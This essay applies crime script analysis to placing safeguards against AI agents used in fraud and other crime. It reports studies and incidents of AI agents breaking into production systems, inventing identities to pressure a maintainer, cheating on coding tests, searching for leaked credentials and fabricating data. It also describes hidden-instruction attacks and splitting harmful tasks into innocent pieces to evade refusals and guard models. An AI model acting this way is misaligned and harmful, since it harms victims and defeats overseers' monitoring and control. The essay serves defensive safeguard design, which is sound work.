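# Using crime script analysis to design safeguards for AI agents

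## Crime scripts, opportunity reduction and what AI agents can reach

Crime script analysis is a method in criminology for working out how people commit a particular kind of offence. A crime script is an ordered account of the steps, people, tools and places that the offence requires. Each step, such as preparing or getting away, is a point where somebody might make the offence harder, riskier or less rewarding. Criminologists have used the method since the early 1990s. It belongs to situational crime prevention, which reduces crime by changing the opportunities for it rather than the people who commit it.

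Crime script analysis can also help the people who build and run AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts, devices or other people. It can look somebody up, write to them, place an order or make a payment. An offender who gets an agent to do these things no longer has to do them personally or find an accomplice. A safeguard is any measure by a developer, operator, platform or device maker that blocks, slows, exposes or records such a step. Designers need to know which steps an offence requires in order to decide where to put safeguards.

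### Scripts in restaurants and in crime

The script idea comes from cognitive science. In the 1970s Roger Schank, who worked on artificial intelligence, and the psychologist Robert Abelson wanted to simulate on a computer how people understand text. Stories leave most things out. If a woman in a story orders soup and then pays, readers assume that she ate it. To explain this, Schank and Abelson proposed that people have stock knowledge of routine events, which they called scripts. Their favourite example was the restaurant: the customer enters, waits for a seat, gets the menu, orders, eats, gets the bill, pays and leaves. The order matters because earlier events make later ones possible. A script also has roles, props and a location, and it comes in variants called tracks, such as one for cafeterias and another for expensive restaurants.

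In 1994 the criminologist Derek Cornish applied this idea to crime in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. He complained that people who designed preventive measures had only fragments of information about how offenders worked, so they concentrated on the moments that looked promising, above all the choice of target. Police, for example, knew a good deal about how professional thieves disguised stolen cars, because that helped with detection, but had collected much less information that would help prevent the theft.

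Cornish therefore proposed a standard sequence for analysing any offence. The offender prepares, often well away from the scene, then enters the setting and waits for the right conditions or creates them. Next come the actions that lead up to the offence, the main act, its aftermath and the exit. Cornish illustrated the sequence with a subway mugging, and noted that he had left out further steps in which the robber gets rid of jewellery and credit cards. So the analyst has to decide where a script stops, and the offence may well continue past that point.

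A fixed sequence is useful mainly because it shows what analysts don't know. "Crimes as Scripts", a second paper by Cornish, in Zahm and Cromwell's *Proceedings of the International Seminar on Environmental Criminology and Crime Analysis* (1994), sorts published research on people who steal cars for transport into seven steps. The thieves equip themselves and pick companions, go to a public car park, pass over the cars with alarms, get into an older one, start it, use it, and abandon it the next day. Sorting the research this way showed that it contained very little about preparation, search, mistakes or what became of the car. An analyst who only summarised what the thieves had talked about might never have noticed these gaps.

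Everybody in a restaurant knows the script, and most of them want it to go smoothly. In a crime script, the offender works in a hostile setting, with a cast that includes people who would refuse if they understood what was going on. This difference matters a great deal for AI agents, which can now be unwitting participants too. Cornish, in the Zahm and Cromwell volume, observed that offenders get the cooperation of such people by force or deception, and he quoted Schank and Abelson's remark that participants in a personal script may not know they are in one. His example was a ring that steals, conceals, disguises, markets and sells cars, with a different cast at each stage.

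Because the setting is hostile, scripts also change. Cornish thought that obstacles were the main thing experienced offenders learned to handle, and that they built up detours and alternative routes as they went. This is why a safeguard that closes one step may simply send the offender to a substitute, another way of completing the same step. (Criminologists call the wider phenomenon, offending that moves after prevention, displacement.)

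Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, argued that the notion of a script, borrowed from cognitive science, was rather unclear and too narrow for the research that had grown up around it. Part of the trouble is that "script" can mean the knowledge in an offender's head or the account an analyst puts together from interviews, case files and other sources. Cornish used it for both. With AI agents, the second meaning is much safer, because an analyst can list the steps that a fraud requires without claiming anything about what goes on inside a language model.

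### Choices, opportunities and controllers

Two older ideas explain why changing a step should change the amount of crime. One is the rational choice view of offending, which Cornish developed with Ronald Clarke. On this view, offenders act for a purpose and choose among the options they can see, weighing effort, risk and reward, though often hurriedly and with poor information. The features that sway the choice differ from crime to crime, so each type of crime needs its own analysis.

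Maurice Cusson gave a historical example in the same Zahm and Cromwell volume. In the nineteenth century, the new science of toxicology made poisonings likely to be discovered. Cusson held that a run of notorious cases between 1840 and 1870 persuaded most would-be poisoners that the risk was too great. He gave no figures, but the mechanism is clear enough. Poisoning became harder to get away with, even though people's motives for poisoning their relatives presumably changed little.

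The other idea is routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979. It holds that a crime occurs when a likely offender and a suitable target come together without a capable guardian present. Cohen and Felson took the supply of likely offenders as given and explained crime by the other two elements. Later writers added other people who might prevent a crime, and their scheme now has three kinds of controller. A handler restrains the offender, a guardian protects the target, and a place manager controls the setting. If a boy steals from a shop, these might be his mother, the store detective and the shopkeeper.

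Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, applied this scheme to incidents in which AI agents broke rules. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had no handler, because OpenAI had no monitor reading their reasoning. OpenAI was also a lax place manager, because its internal software repository gave the agents a way out to the internet. Hugging Face had a guardian of sorts in its security system, which detected the attack but did not raise an alert urgent enough to call out the team on duty. A controller must therefore be able to intervene as well as be present.

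How far the scheme applies online is debatable. Cohen and Felson assumed an offender and a target in the same place at the same time, but on a network the two may never meet. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that critics have raised this objection since 2005 and that later work has partly answered it. They claim only that the incidents they studied fit the pattern routine activity theory describes, which does not show that a better guardian would have prevented them. They also had to rely on incidents that somebody had noticed and chosen to disclose.

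Situational crime prevention turns the two ideas into five aims: increase the effort, increase the risk, reduce the rewards, reduce provocations and remove excuses. Criminologists have sorted 25 techniques under these aims. For AI agents, Lemieux and Abouzeid say that a properly isolated test environment increases the effort and monitoring increases the risk. Telling the agent plainly what it may touch removes an excuse, and a task with no permitted solution is a provocation.

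Some aims of opportunity reduction work differently on an agent than on a person. The rational choice view assumes an offender with something to lose, but Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that an agent bears none of the consequences of its actions, which fall on the developer and the victim. When a human offender is using the agent, changing the risks and rewards can still influence that person. Increasing the effort required can affect both, since a blocked payment stops the agent whether or not anyone is deterred.

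Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested a guardian on AI agents. They gave five models 20 small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so that an agent could pass every test only by cheating. In half of the 600 runs, the instructions said that a human auditor would review every change to the files. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 per cent of its runs, Qwen in 69 per cent and DeepSeek in 65 per cent. Mentioning the auditor had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple testing. In a later, exploratory set of 280 runs with seven models, a single sentence stating that the specification took priority eliminated the cheating. This roughly amounts to removing an excuse, and it worked far better than the threat of inspection.

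These were laboratory tasks with no victims, and a criminal using an agent won't include the helpful sentence. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that whatever discourages people will also discourage agents. GPT-5.6 cheated most in the registered runs, although it had never endorsed a shortcut when Ozer and Nti asked it about the choice beforehand.

### What an agent can affect

Definitions of an agent vary. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) adopts an old one from computer science, in which an agent is autonomous software that has social ability, reacts to its surroundings and takes initiative. For crime prevention, it is more useful to ask about an agent's reach, which is whatever it can affect outside the conversation. Reach can be digital (accounts, messages and payments) or physical (devices, robots and hired people).

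The difference affects how much time a safeguard has. *AIR* (2026), a study of how to detect and contain incidents while an agent is running, tested an agent that writes and runs code, one that operates a computer, and an embodied one that handles objects. The code agent often finished its tasks in one or two steps, while the embodied agent took many. A monitor that relies on a pattern building up over several steps would have had little evidence to use with the code agent.

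Campedelli expects agents to change digital crimes such as fraud and hacking first, because offenders can commit them entirely through networks. Campedelli expects robbery, burglary and assault to change later, because they require a body. Two criteria determine how soon agents could change a given crime: whether it requires physical abilities that current systems lack, and whether people outside armies and laboratories could realistically obtain the necessary machines.

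This is sensible about robots but it leaves out hired people. An agent with a messaging account and some money doesn't need a body if it can hire someone to do the physical work. The closest evidence comes from tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran in July 2026 with internet access. As Lemieux and Abouzeid recount, one agent researched the volunteers who maintained a real software project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Nobody in that episode did anything physical, so it is an inference that an agent could get a stranger to turn up at an address, though it doesn't seem a very big one.

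### How an agent comes to take part

A recruited agent is one that somebody has brought into an offence by asking it openly, deceiving it about the purpose, or hiding instructions in something it reads. Different people are in a position to notice each method.

When a user openly asks for help with a crime, stopping them depends on whether the model refuses. Deception removes the chance to refuse by making the step look innocent, though many steps of a crime look innocent anyway. For example, a stalker might look up where a person works, but so might someone sending a wedding invitation.

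Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) compared these two routes at the UK AI Security Institute in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They wrote sets of questions about romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Each set sought the same information in two versions, one with a stated criminal purpose and one with a respectable purpose. They put the questions to 14 language models, for a total of 20,088 evaluations, and graded how usable the answers were on a six-point scale.

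The respectable wording got more help, but 88.5 per cent of all answers were refusals or generalities, and only 5.6 per cent gave material ready for use. The choice of model mattered more than the wording. Among models altered to remove their safety training, 22.5 per cent of answers gave ready-to-use material. An offender with such a model can simply ask it for help, so safeguards have to come from the platforms, payment services and device makers whose systems the agent must pass through.

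Mai and colleagues tested written advice, though, and no model in their study sent a message or opened an account. They regarded autonomous execution as beyond the models of the time. That judgement soon became outdated. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026, single agents worked on their own for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

Hidden instructions work differently, because the offender does not have to be the agent's user. Someone plants text in a web page, a document or a message, and an agent that reads it during a legitimate task may follow it as a command. The user may be the victim. A handler who watches only the user's requests will see nothing wrong. Campedelli lists an experiment in which malicious instructions spread from one language model to the next across a network. In the AI Security Institute's tests, some agents themselves planted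 instructions for other automated systems.

That last case is a separate problem, in which agents break rules unprompted. The roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face had been assigned a set of security exercises, and no human directed the attack. Lemieux and Abouzeid study only incidents of this sort and exclude misuse by humans, so their findings apply to recruited agents by analogy. The analogy is good for the setting, since a closed network connection stops an agent whether or not a person directed it. It is weaker for the offender, because a recruited agent has a person behind it who chose the target, stands to gain, and can try again with another tool.

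The two problems can also occur in the same offence. Someone may give an agent a job that sounds lawful, and the agent may do more than they asked, as when the agent in the Institute's test began inventing identities to finish its task.

### Criminologists and machines

In criminology, Keith Hayward and Matthijs Maas distinguished in 2021 between crimes with, against and by AI. In crimes with AI, a person uses it as a tool. Crimes against AI exploit a weakness in an AI system, for instance by corrupting its training data. In crimes by AI, the system acts as an intermediary with some autonomy, as when an automated shopping agent bought illegal goods online in a case from 2015. Open requests and deception fall under crimes with AI. Hidden instructions fall under crimes both against and with AI, because the offender first exploits the agent and then uses it.

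Campedelli thinks that criminologists have spent too long on AI as a tool. Campedelli's 2026 paper in *Theory and Society* calls for a criminology of machines that would treat agents as participants in society and study how they interact with one another. It distinguishes systems that people build for illicit ends from unplanned deviance that emerges among agents with harmless aims. The standard example of unplanned deviance is price-setting programs that learn to keep prices high without any agreement. Theories about how people learn crime from their friends may not fit such cases, since machines have no guilt or empathy and can copy each other far faster than people can.

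The tool view remains more useful than this suggests for offences directed by a human, because a crime script starts from the aim, and the stalker or thief still supplies that. But the invitation to criminologists was overdue. Campedelli notes that a review of nearly 100 pages on the risks from interacting agents does not contain the word "criminology".

Since then, a few researchers have applied criminology to AI agents, mostly without using crime scripts. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* is one example. Another, *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), simulates how often agents would cause an incident outside their test environment. The simulated rate was 2.50 per cent with weak controls, 1.87 per cent with network isolation alone, 1.09 per cent with monitoring alone and 0.30 per cent with several layered controls. Layered controls also performed best in all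 300 variations of the assumptions. These figures are simulation results, so they depend on the inputs the modellers chose.

Lemieux and Abouzeid use crime scripts briefly. In one incident they discuss, an agent failed to retrieve some data by ordinary means, searched for leaked credentials, and finally made the numbers up. They think the easiest point to intervene is between the failed retrieval and the search, when a developer can reward the agent for stopping. Mai and colleagues divide fraud into planning, reconnaissance, falsification, engagement, evasion and scaling. This is very nearly a crime script, although scaling is less a step than a way of repeating the others.

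The source that most directly connects crime script analysis with AI is an August 2026 blog post from the security company Cisco Talos, *Describing attacks with crime script analysis*. It sets out a seven-step script for the fraud in which an employee gets an urgent payment request that seems to come from the boss. The first four steps, which are research and preparation, used to take so much time that fraudsters mainly targeted larger businesses. Cisco Talos argues that AI makes small targets worth the trouble, citing an attempt on the treasurer of a community sports club.

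The post then identifies points in the script where someone could intervene. Defenders could publish fictitious organisations for the fraudsters' agents to find, and block whoever writes to them. AI providers could look for repeated patterns of reconnaissance, email services could limit unusual bursts of mail, and the firm could verify and delay payments. Cisco Talos considers the email service the best placed of these to intervene. The post gives no figures to support that ranking, and its author imagined the script rather than reconstructing it from a set of cases.

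## Choosing the offence and building its script

An imagined crime script, like the one from Cisco Talos, can look as orderly as one built from real cases. To build a script from cases, an analyst picks a specific offence and gathers evidence of how people commit it. The analyst then drafts the steps, records the people, tools, places and decisions that each involves, and checks the result. The choice of offence comes first because an analyst who chooses too broadly will collect evidence about several different crimes.

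### How specific to be

Cornish used the example of a subway mugging to show how specific the chosen offence should be. He described four levels. The broadest is theft of property, which includes robbery, which includes robbery from the person, which includes mugging on the subway. The last and most specific level is called the track. Each more specific level gives a designer more to work with. Little can be done about theft in general, but a subway mugger has to deal with platforms, exits, staff and other passengers.

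Cornish recommended working upward through these levels. The analyst begins with one actual crime and finds out in detail how the offender carried it out, then collects similar crimes and groups those that share important features into a track. He recommended starting at the bottom because researchers knew too little about most crimes to say in advance which differences mattered. For example, people who take cars for a short time go for different types of vehicle, which may affect both how they steal them and how to prevent the thefts. An analyst who started from "car theft" could easily miss this. Cornish was especially wary of broad groupings based on one or two features, often chosen through "armchair speculation". He thought even tracks would be tentative, since offenders change their techniques quickly.

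"AI-enabled fraud" is the sort of grouping he had in mind, because its members share only a tool. A romance scammer and someone impersonating a chief executive might both use an AI agent. But the scammer needs weeks of conversation with a lonely person, while the impersonator needs one employee to approve one payment quickly. A safeguard that detects long, intimate conversations would miss the impersonator.

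No fixed rule determines where one track ends and another begins. Cornish suggested looking at whatever matters for prevention, such as the offender's goals, targets, locations, risks and rewards, and the skills and accomplices the crime requires. By that standard, an offence in which the user openly asks an agent for help and one in which the agent obeys hidden instructions are different tracks, because different people can stop them. An offence probably doesn't need its own track if the agent only helps the offender write letters faster.

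The analyst also has to get the motive right. A joyrider and a thief who exports cars might take the same car from the same street but need different things afterwards, so an analyst who confuses them will get the later steps wrong.

General safeguards are still possible. Cornish accepted that one measure might work against several crimes if they shared a step, such as breaking into premises, but he thought this would be hard to plan. It may be easier with AI agents, because so much of what they do goes through accounts and payments. But an analyst still has to write both scripts to find out whether two offences share a step.

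### What each source misses

Few analysts collect all their own evidence. Dehghanniri, in *Goal-driven Elaboration of Crime Scripts*, reviewed the literature from 1994 to 2016. The search returned 543 publications, of which 289 were relevant, and 61 of these contained a total of 100 original scripts. Forty-nine of the 61 gave some information about their data, and only three relied entirely on the researchers' own data. The others drew at least partly on material produced for another purpose, such as court records, police reports and surveys, and that purpose affects what the material leaves out.

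Court files concentrate on what the prosecution had to prove, so they cover the main act well but often lack detail about preparation, much of which is legal. For example, a court may not need to establish which emails an agent wrote to convict someone of fraud. Court files also cover only the people who were caught. In police files, the context and order of events are in the written narratives rather than in structured data such as dates, postcodes and crime classifications (Lukmanjaya et al., 2026). An analyst therefore can't build a script from the structured data alone.

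Offenders know about the preparation, but they may not be able to describe it. Cornish drew on a psychological theory that, with practice, separate steps merge into a routine a person performs without much thought, and the knowledge behind it becomes harder to recall. The most experienced thieves may therefore give the least useful interviews. Cornish advised interviewers to ask about particular occasions rather than what the person usually does, and to let the offender talk freely before probing for what is missing. Good probing requires knowledge of the crime, so the early interviews partly teach the interviewer what to ask. Interviewers should also talk to both beginners and experts, because their scripts differ.

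Victim services hear from people who never go to the police, and they may follow a case for months. But they learn only what the victim knows. Someone who receives threatening messages at a new address knows that the sender found it, but usually not how. One response is to build a script of the victim's experience, as *The prevention of online romance scams using a crime script analysis* (2025) does. A victim script should help in deciding where to put a warning, but it won't show how the scammer chose whom to write to.

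Platform logs avoid the errors of memory and record the order of events to the second. But each company's logs cover only its own service. If an agent looks somebody up on one site, writes to them on another and pays through a third, no company has the whole script. Logs also don't record the purpose of each action.

Developers' reports of misuse are the closest thing to evidence of how real offenders use deployed agents. But like the incidents that Lemieux and Abouzeid studied, they include only what a company detected and decided to disclose. If an offender switches to a model without safety training, the original developer can no longer observe what they do.

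The usual remedy is to combine sources that have different gaps. Dehghanniri and Borrion, in *Toward a More Structured Crime Modelling Method*, mention a study of online piracy groups that took most of its data from court proceedings and used other sources to check and supplement them. Adding sources that share the same gaps doesn't help much. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, in *Love as Bait*, built a script of online romance scams from existing research, starting with 318 search results and 14 additional sources. Using existing research is an efficient way to begin, but if most of those studies had interviewed victims, the script would miss whatever victims don't see.

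### Crimes that went wrong

Most of these sources over-represent crimes that succeeded or got far enough for someone to notice. Cornish wanted analysts to ask specifically about failed attempts and abandoned plans. These cases can show what stopped a crime, which completed crimes cannot, and nobody has to run an experiment. He listed ways the theft of a fast car might fail partway through, and suggested that studies of this kind could further confirm which preventive measures work.

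Abandoned attempts also show the offender's rule for giving up. Some people go home when they see an alarm and others try the next car, so these cases are early evidence about displacement. For the same reason, in earlier work on identity theft, Dehghanniri and Borrion decided to include in their script both the attacks that would succeed despite an authentication system and those that would fail because of it.

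AI companies are unusually well placed to study failed attempts at crime, because a refused request or a blocked payment can leave a record even when no crime follows. These records are hard to interpret. A user who stops asking after a refusal may have given up or may be getting the same help elsewhere, and the company can't tell which from its own logs.

### From evidence to a draft

The standard sequence described earlier, from preparation to exit, works well as a list of questions to ask of the evidence, but it doesn't suit every offence. Dehghanniri describes a study of illegal waste by Lisa Tompson and Spencer Chainey, who replaced the sequence with the stages that waste passes through: creation, storage, collection, transport, treatment and disposal. The draft should also include branches where the evidence shows substitutes for a step.

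People who watch the same crime can write very different scripts of it. Dehghanniri studied this variation by giving 21 Dutch undergraduates in safety and security a short training and showing them a 33-second silent video of an armed robbery at a corner shop. The video looped for 15 minutes while each student wrote a script. The scripts contained 40 different steps in total, but the median script had only eight. Only five steps appeared in more than half of the scripts: the robber enters, threatens the employees with a gun, tells them to fill a bag with cash, takes the bag and leaves. Nineteen steps appeared in just one script each.

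Only a few students wrote down that a customer walked out just before the robber came in, though this probably influenced when he entered. Few recorded an action twice when the robber repeated it. But his first threat was presumably meant to get the money, and his last, on his way out, to stop anyone following him, so the two threats are different steps that call for different safeguards. The students also added things they couldn't have seen or heard, including what the robber said.

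These were beginners writing in a second language about a single half-minute video, so experienced analysts might agree more. But the video was very simple evidence, and the beginners all watched the same one. Analysts who start from many court files could disagree far more.

The table below rearranges part of the combined script to show what an analyst should record for each step. The last column separates what the camera showed from what the students supposed.

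| Step | People | Tools | Place | Decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Robber | Gun, bag, mask | Various shops | Which shop to rob | Supposed |
| Entry | Robber, departing customer | Gun | Shop door | Whether to wait until customers leave | Customer leaving: seen. Robber waiting: supposed |
| Main act | Robber, two employees, arriving customer | Gun, bag | Counter | How to deal with the new customer | Seen |
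| Exit | Robber, employees | Gun, bag | Shop door | Whether to threaten the employees again | Threat: seen. Reason for it: supposed |
| Disposal | Robber | Gun, mask, cash | Elsewhere | What to get rid of and what to do with the money | Supposed |

For an offence involving an AI agent, the last column should record whether each step was observed in a deployed agent, observed in a simulation or inferred by analogy with older crime. Otherwise a designer may build an expensive safeguard for a step that someone only thought was likely.

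### The charge of guesswork

Ekblom and Gill found the notion of a script unclear and distinguished empirical scripts, which describe what offenders do, from explanatory scripts, which account for it. The table illustrates the difference. That a customer left and a robber then entered is an observation. That he waited for her to leave is an explanation, which is useful because it implies that having other people around would put him off. Ekblom and Gill also accepted that even a strictly empirical description will attribute some purpose to the offender, as "enters the shop to rob it" does. Analysts can't avoid this kind of interpretation, but they can label it as interpretation in the script.

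Dehghanniri and Borrion argued that most crime scripts are based on intuition and that their authors rarely explain how they made them. Of the 473 studies at that stage of their literature review, only 83 gave any details of the scripting process. None of the studies they examined explicitly dealt with assessing the finished script. Dehghanniri also found that 73 per cent of the 341 authors in the final review had published only once on the subject, so most people who write about crime scripts have had little practice.

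Their remedy is a life cycle with eight stages. The analyst formulates the problem, including what the script is for, and works out what information that use requires. The analyst then selects sources, checks and improves the data, and extracts the relevant information. The last three stages are choosing a format, usually a table, organising the material into a script, and evaluating it. Stages can be repeated or left out. Dehghanniri and Borrion drew on methods that others had described and ideas from software engineering, and consulted two people who had written scripts. This makes the life cycle a sensible checklist but doesn't show that people who follow it write better scripts.

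In 2013, Hervé Borrion proposed twelve criteria for the final stage. Dehghanniri later illustrated three of them with a script in which an employee uses an absent colleague's computer to create a false customer and authorise fictitious invoices.

Completeness means including whatever significantly affects the crime, even if the offender doesn't do it. Dehghanniri added a step in which the firm confirms each new invoice, which suggested a new safeguard of notifying both the issuer and the manager at once and waiting at least one working day before accepting a confirmation. Parsimony means leaving out whatever doesn't serve the script's purpose. The original script had separate steps for leaving the application and leaving the system, and the first could be removed because nobody had proposed a safeguard for it. Traceability means that a reader can see why a detail is there. One of Cornish's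 car theft scripts includes the choice of an older Ford Cortina, and Dehghanniri asks whether this is meant to show which cars are at risk, explain why the theft was possible, or help someone design a safeguard.

Stating the purpose in advance also has a drawback. In another experiment, Dehghanniri asked three groups to script the theft of a bank card and told each group something different about how the script would be used. People tended to select what seemed relevant to the stated purpose and ignore the rest. An analyst who knows a script is meant for AI safeguards will probably notice every message and login, but may leave out the neighbour who saw a stranger at the door. It would be worth having a second person draft the script without being told about the AI.

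There is also a case for intuition, since structured methods take time to learn. Dehghanniri concedes that researchers who documented their scripts poorly may have worked carefully and not reported it. A bigger problem for both sides is that the review found no attempt in over two decades to measure what scripting techniques contribute. One group of researchers tested a script on child sex trafficking by using it in a brainstorming session about interventions, but nobody could tell how much the script had helped because there was no comparison group working from a worse script or none at all.

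### Drafts by language models

Reading hundreds of case files is slow, so it is an obvious job for a language model. The closest published accuracy figures cover parts of this work rather than whole scripts. In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 to find the passage in Slovak criminal judgments that describes what the offender did. Its output fully matched the human labels in 91.75 per cent of cases. That is accurate enough to save a lot of reading, but this figure does not measure whether the model could combine a hundred such passages into one script.

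*FinSafetyBench* (2026), a test of how safely language models behave in financial settings, uses a model to summarise the offender's actions and methods in legal cases. The model is instructed to cover one type of crime and ignore any others in the same case. The same instruction would suit a script analyst, who also needs to keep tracks separate.

Putting the steps in order appears to be harder. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 571 Korean phone scam cases in which the caller pretended to be a prosecutor. They labelled the purpose of the scammers' remarks and checked which purposes followed one another more often than chance would predict, to separate the script from improvisation. They then tested whether language models could detect the scam and predict the scammer's next remark from the conversation so far. GPT-4o, a general model that much stronger ones have since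 replaced, detected scams with 90 per cent accuracy but scored only 0.45 for predicting the next remark. A small Korean model they trained on the cases scored 0.98 for detection and 0.68 for prediction. Another language model graded the predictions, and its grades correlated strongly with those of two human experts on a sample.

So a model may recognise a crime easily and still be poor at predicting what happens next, and training on real cases made a large difference. Both results concern one very repetitive kind of scam. Current models would surely do better than GPT-4o, but Kim and colleagues didn't ask any model to write a script from scratch, so the scores don't measure how accurate a drafted script would be.

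It makes sense to treat a model's draft like one of the 21 students' scripts. It may include steps that a human analyst missed, and it may fill gaps with plausible inventions. Requiring a passage from the evidence for every step would expose most of the invented ones. Several drafts from the same model are not independent, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a person who has read the files.

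### What to publish

A good crime script explains how to commit a crime, which makes publishing it a problem. Dehghanniri suspects that some analysts don't publish their scripts because the scripts draw on intelligence reports or contain details that might help offenders, so the true number of scripts is probably well above 100.

Some steps in a crime script are much more dangerous to describe than others. Reading that a robber waits for the customers to leave is little help to an offender, but a method for getting past a particular identity check could be. AI agents increase the danger because an ordered list of steps, with the necessary tools and decisions, is quite close to a set of instructions for an agent. Someone who gives a script to an agent may not need to understand it, let alone be able to carry it out themselves.

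An analyst can reduce the danger by describing each step in terms of what it achieves. "The offender obtains the target's address" is enough for a designer to ask who holds addresses and how they release them. Under Borrion's parsimony criterion, a technical detail that leads to no safeguard shouldn't be in the script anyway. If a detail does matter to a safeguard, the analyst can keep it in a working version for the people who run that safeguard and leave it out of the published one. The instructions in *FinSafetyBench* call for technical details and forbid vague summaries, which is reasonable for material that stays with researchers but would be a poor rule for publication.

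Withholding details makes a script harder to check, and outsiders already struggle to check work in this field. The sources, number of cases and drafting method can nearly always be published because they would not help an offender. Where other details are withheld, a few independent reviewers could read the full script and say whether the evidence supports it.

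## Finding the steps an AI agent could supply

A finished crime script shows what an offence requires, but not which steps an AI agent could take over. To find those, an analyst can ask whether each step is necessary, whether an agent can do it now, how much better the agent would be than the offender's other means, and whether the step would look harmless to somebody who saw nothing else.

### Marking a step

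The analyst should judge whether a step is necessary by what it achieves. A fraudster who poses as a chief executive has to find out who can approve payments, so that step is necessary. An agent could do it, but the fraudster doesn't need one, because anyone could find this out from the company's website. Other steps, such as polishing the wording of a message, only make the crime more likely to succeed. The analyst should mark these too, but an offender can skip them if a safeguard blocks them.

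An agent may fail to supply a step because it lacks the ability or because it refuses. It is best to record the two separately, because an offender who meets a refusal can try another model, but that won't help with a step that no model can perform. Ability and refusal both change with each new release, so every entry needs a date as well as a label for its evidence.

Without the agent, an offender could still use a search engine, their own skill, an accomplice or an AI model without safety training. If they could do the step by hand in ten minutes, removing the agent adds ten minutes of work per target. That is trivial for one target but comes to about a month of full-time work for a thousand, so how much removing the agent hinders an offender depends on how often they intend to repeat the script.

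How harmless a step looks affects who could stop it, though not how important it is. If the request sounds innocent, the safeguard has to come from someone who can see more of the script than the model can.

An analyst might mark four steps of the payment fraud like this. The marks are illustrative judgements, not findings.

| What the step achieves | Necessary? | Can an agent do it now? | Better than other means? | Harmless alone? |
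|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning who approves payments | Yes | Yes | Much faster across many firms, hardly better for one | Yes |
| Writing to the employee as the boss | Yes | Able, but may refuse if the purpose is plain | A little for a fluent writer, a lot for a poor one | Often |
| Overcoming the employee's doubts | Usually | Yes against simulated people, unknown against real ones | Unknown | Sometimes |
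| Receiving the money | Yes | Doubtful without an account in somebody's name | Little | Sometimes |

The last step is still worth considering even though the agent adds least to it, because if the offender still needs a bank account, a bank can stop the fraud no matter how well the agent did the research.

### Splitting an offence into innocent requests

When most steps look harmless, an offender may not have to lie to the agent, because they can ask for one step at a time. Someone preparing the payment fraud might ask who runs a firm's accounts department, then whether its chief executive is travelling this week, then for a short email about an overdue invoice. Each request has many possible honest explanations, so a reviewer who judges them one by one would be right to allow each of them. The fraud would still go ahead, because the requests are evidence of harm only in combination, and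 the reviewer never sees them together.

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured how much difference splitting a harmful task into pieces makes. They wrote 253 harmful tasks for agents working with a company's databases, messages and files. The tasks included data theft, financial crime, tampering with audit records and harassment of employees. Seven agents received each task either whole or split into an average of six pieces. When a task was split, the agents kept no memory of earlier pieces.

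Six of the seven agents refused 88 to 96 per cent of the whole tasks. When the tasks were split into pieces, these agents refused at least one piece in only 6 to 17 per cent of the tasks. They fully completed no more than 3 per cent of the whole tasks, but 43 to 68 per cent of the split ones. The seventh agent, a small model called Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused only 24 per cent of the whole tasks.

Kothamasu and colleagues also showed the pieces, one at a time, to three guard models, which are separate models that classify requests as safe or unsafe, and these rated about 97 per cent of the pieces benign. The figure is high partly because the tasks were built to divide into harmless pieces, and some real offences surely divide less neatly. But offenders have already split tasks when using deployed agents. The paper cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which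 the attackers broke their work into subtasks for the company's coding agent.

When agents failed to complete a split task, it was usually through incompetence. Refusals accounted for 3 to 32 per cent of failures, depending on the agent. The stronger models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than smaller and older models from the same companies. Kothamasu and colleagues read the records and attributed this to overthinking.

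The experiment also helps show what an offender could do by other means. A small Llama model from 2024, altered to refuse nothing, completed none of the 253 whole tasks. An offender with only that model would gain a lot from splitting a task and giving the pieces to a better model. But the Llama model is weak. Qwen3-Coder-30B, which anybody can download, completed 16 per cent of the whole tasks and 32 per cent of the split ones. The best downloadable models are now only some months behind the leading ones, so a mark based on the Llama result would soon be wrong.

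A monitor can partly correct the problem by looking at more than one request. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), a monitor that considered a user's earlier requests consistently did better than one that judged each request separately. But such a monitor covers only one provider's service. An alarm doesn't show that the step would otherwise have succeeded. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports that monitors flagged a large share of users whose harmful request the agent was about to decline anyway.

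### How much one step is worth

Suppose an offence has five necessary steps, and that success at one has no effect on the chance of success at the next. This is a hypothetical, with invented numbers. The chance of completing the whole offence is then the five chances multiplied together:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If a crime requires five steps and each succeeds half the time, the crime succeeds 3 per cent of the time. An agent that raises every step's success rate to 90 per cent raises the crime's to 59 per cent. A safeguard that returns just one step to 50 per cent lowers the crime's success rate to 33 per cent.

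The same safeguard is much less useful against an unskilled offender. If each of the other four steps succeeds only half the time, bringing the fifth step's success rate back down from 90 to 50 per cent lowers the overall success rate from 6 per cent to 3. So a safeguard on one step becomes more useful as agents get better at the others.

These calculations assume that the offender has no substitute for the blocked step. Suppose instead that whenever the agent fails at it, the offender can use another method that works 80 per cent of the time. The agent completes the step in half of all cases and the other method completes it in four-fifths of the rest, so the step succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The overall success rate then returns to 59 per cent, as if the safeguard did not exist. Even a poor substitute helps the offender a good deal.

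| Hypothetical case | Chance of completing the offence |
|---|---|
| Five steps at 50% | 3% |
| Five steps at 90% | 59% |
| Four at 90%, one at 50% | 33% |
| The same, with a substitute that works half the time | 49% |
| The same, with a substitute that works 80% of the time | 59% |

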